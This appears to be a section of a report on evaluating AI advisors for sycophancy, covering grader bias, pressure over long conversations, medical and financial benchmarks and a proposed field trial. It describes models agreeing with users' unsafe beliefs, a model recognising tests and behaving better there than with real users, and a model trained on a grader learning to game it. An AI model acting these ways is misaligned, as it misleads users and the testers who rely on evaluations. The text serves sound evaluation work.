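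A grader's mistakes matter most if they are more common in one version of a case than in another. Suppose the grader wrongly reports a changed recommendation in 1% of ordinary replies, but in 5% of sympathetic ones because they sound less firm. An advisor that never changed its recommendation would then appear to have a recommendation shift of 4 percentage points. This is the main reason to have a program compare the recommendations and use the AI grader only for the rest of the reply.

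Developers should also keep the test out of training. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that a model rewarded by their grader would learn to match how the grader applies the rules, which could drift away from good behaviour.

### Long conversations and suspicious models

Advisors often give way later in a conversation. In Pulipaka and colleagues' ten-turn conversations, 94% of the sycophancy failures that the grader cited came after the first reply. In Joy and Farhan's study, patients used a different argument in each message, and the models' resistance did not weaken steadily.

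| What the patient's message relied on | Replies that agreed with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|
| The opening question | 5.9% |
| Personal experience | 58.5% |
| Friends and family | 39.0% |
| Articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| A demand for agreement | 75.7% |

The drop in the third row is less encouraging than it looks because 46.3% of the replies at that point took no clear position. The averages also include many small or older models. Across all five messages, GPT-5.4-Mini agreed with the unsafe belief 21.9% of the time, compared with 67.9% for Gemma-3-4B.

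The four-version test should therefore run for several messages. In half of the conversations, the investor could repeat her worry without adding anything. In the other half, her fourth message could mention that she needs the money in the spring. An advisor that had learned to keep its position whatever she said would do well in the first group and badly in the second.

A model might also recognise a test and keep to its judgment there, yet defer to real users' concerns. "I'm worried about this headline" followed by a request for advice looks much like a sycophancy test. Testers can make the test harder to recognise by starting from real messages, with permission, and changing only whether the user expresses concern. They could also ask people, or another model, to tell the test messages from real ones, and rewrite any that are easy to spot. Reading the model's reasoning for signs that it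 suspects a test may help, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it. The best check is to compare the test results with a sample of the advisor's real conversations.

### What existing benchmarks cover

Several medical benchmarks test part of this behaviour. Vatanparvar and colleagues describe HealthBench as 5,000 fixed conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, most of them specific to one conversation. Their own benchmark uses a simulated patient who can ask the AI to book appointments or renew prescriptions. It tests whether the AI asks about symptoms first. Many models didn't, and pass rates for judging urgency ranged from 32% to 88%. This is close to testing whether an advisor would discover our patient's second symptom. Joy and Farhan's benchmark and *SycoEval-EM* (2026) both directly test how models respond to pressure. In *SycoEval-EM*, simulated emergency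 patients press for care that guidelines advise against. But the patient's request is always a bad one in both benchmarks, so a model that refused everything would do well.

Financial benchmarks are better at separating good advice from popular advice. *Conv-FinRe* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's stock rankings with the user's actual choices, recent price rises and a calculation of what would suit her. Models that did well on the calculation often matched users' choices poorly. However, the calculation estimates each user's attitude to risk from those same choices, so a user who panicked would look like someone who prefers safety. The benchmark also covers only ten people.

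*ShiJianBench* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring what happens after the conversation. It simulated investors trading at real Chinese fund prices from 2021 to 2026, with and without an AI advisor, after adjusting the simulation to match the overall behaviour of 7,199 real users. DeepSeek V4 scored 81 for the accuracy and personal relevance of its advice, compared with 56 for a simple set of personalised rules. But investors did about equally well with either (64.1 with DeepSeek and 64.9 with the rules), so better replies don't necessarily lead to better decisions, at least among simulated investors.

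None of these benchmarks varies both whether the news is noise or informative and whether the user is concerned about it. Zhao and colleagues added and removed the user's views in their tests on financial reports, but they scored only the answers. A developer could build the four-version test by combining Joy and Farhan's style of pressure, Pulipaka and colleagues' rules for acknowledgement, and Gong and colleagues' matched runs.

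### A field trial

A company would have to run a trial with real people to find out whether answering their concerns helps them. It could recruit users of an investment app and, when one of them raised a concern that the advisor confidently judged to be noise, randomly assign that user to one of four groups.

| Group | What the reply contains |
|---|---|
| Omission | The recommendation only |
| One line | The recommendation and "That headline doesn't change my advice" |
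| Engagement | The recommendation and an explanation of the evidence |
| Control for length | The recommendation and equally long general information about funds |

The advisor should settle on its recommendation before the assignment, so that the groups differ only in the rest of the reply. Each user should stay in the same group for the whole trial. If someone in the omission group asks about the headline again, the advisor should answer her, but the researchers should still count her in that group. This will make the groups look more alike, but it is fairer to the users and closer to how people use chatbots.

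The main measure of adherence would be whether investors still held the fund a year later, excluding those who had a good reason to sell. If 3% of the omission group sold without a good reason, the trial would need about 770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction to 1%, and about 3,800 to detect a reduction to 2%. Few people panic in a calm year, so the trial might have to continue until the market falls sharply.

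Adherence could also make a bad advisor look good. If the man who works for the struggling retailer follows advice to invest his emergency savings, he counts as a success. The researchers should therefore interview a random sample from each group about debts, job worries and planned purchases, then ask experts who don't know which group each person was in whether the person's decision suited their circumstances. This would also show whether people who received an explanation were more likely to correct the advisor's mistakes. Investment returns are worth recording, but a single year's returns would mostly reflect luck.

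A medical version could count unnecessary scans and doctor's visits, and ask patients a month later how worried they still were. It would have to exclude anyone with urgent symptoms. It couldn't show whether one approach misses more cases of the rare disease than the other, because at odds of 1 in 50,000, a trial of 10,000 patients would include only 0.2 cases on average. But it could count how many patients in each group go on to mention a second symptom or a relative's diagnosis.
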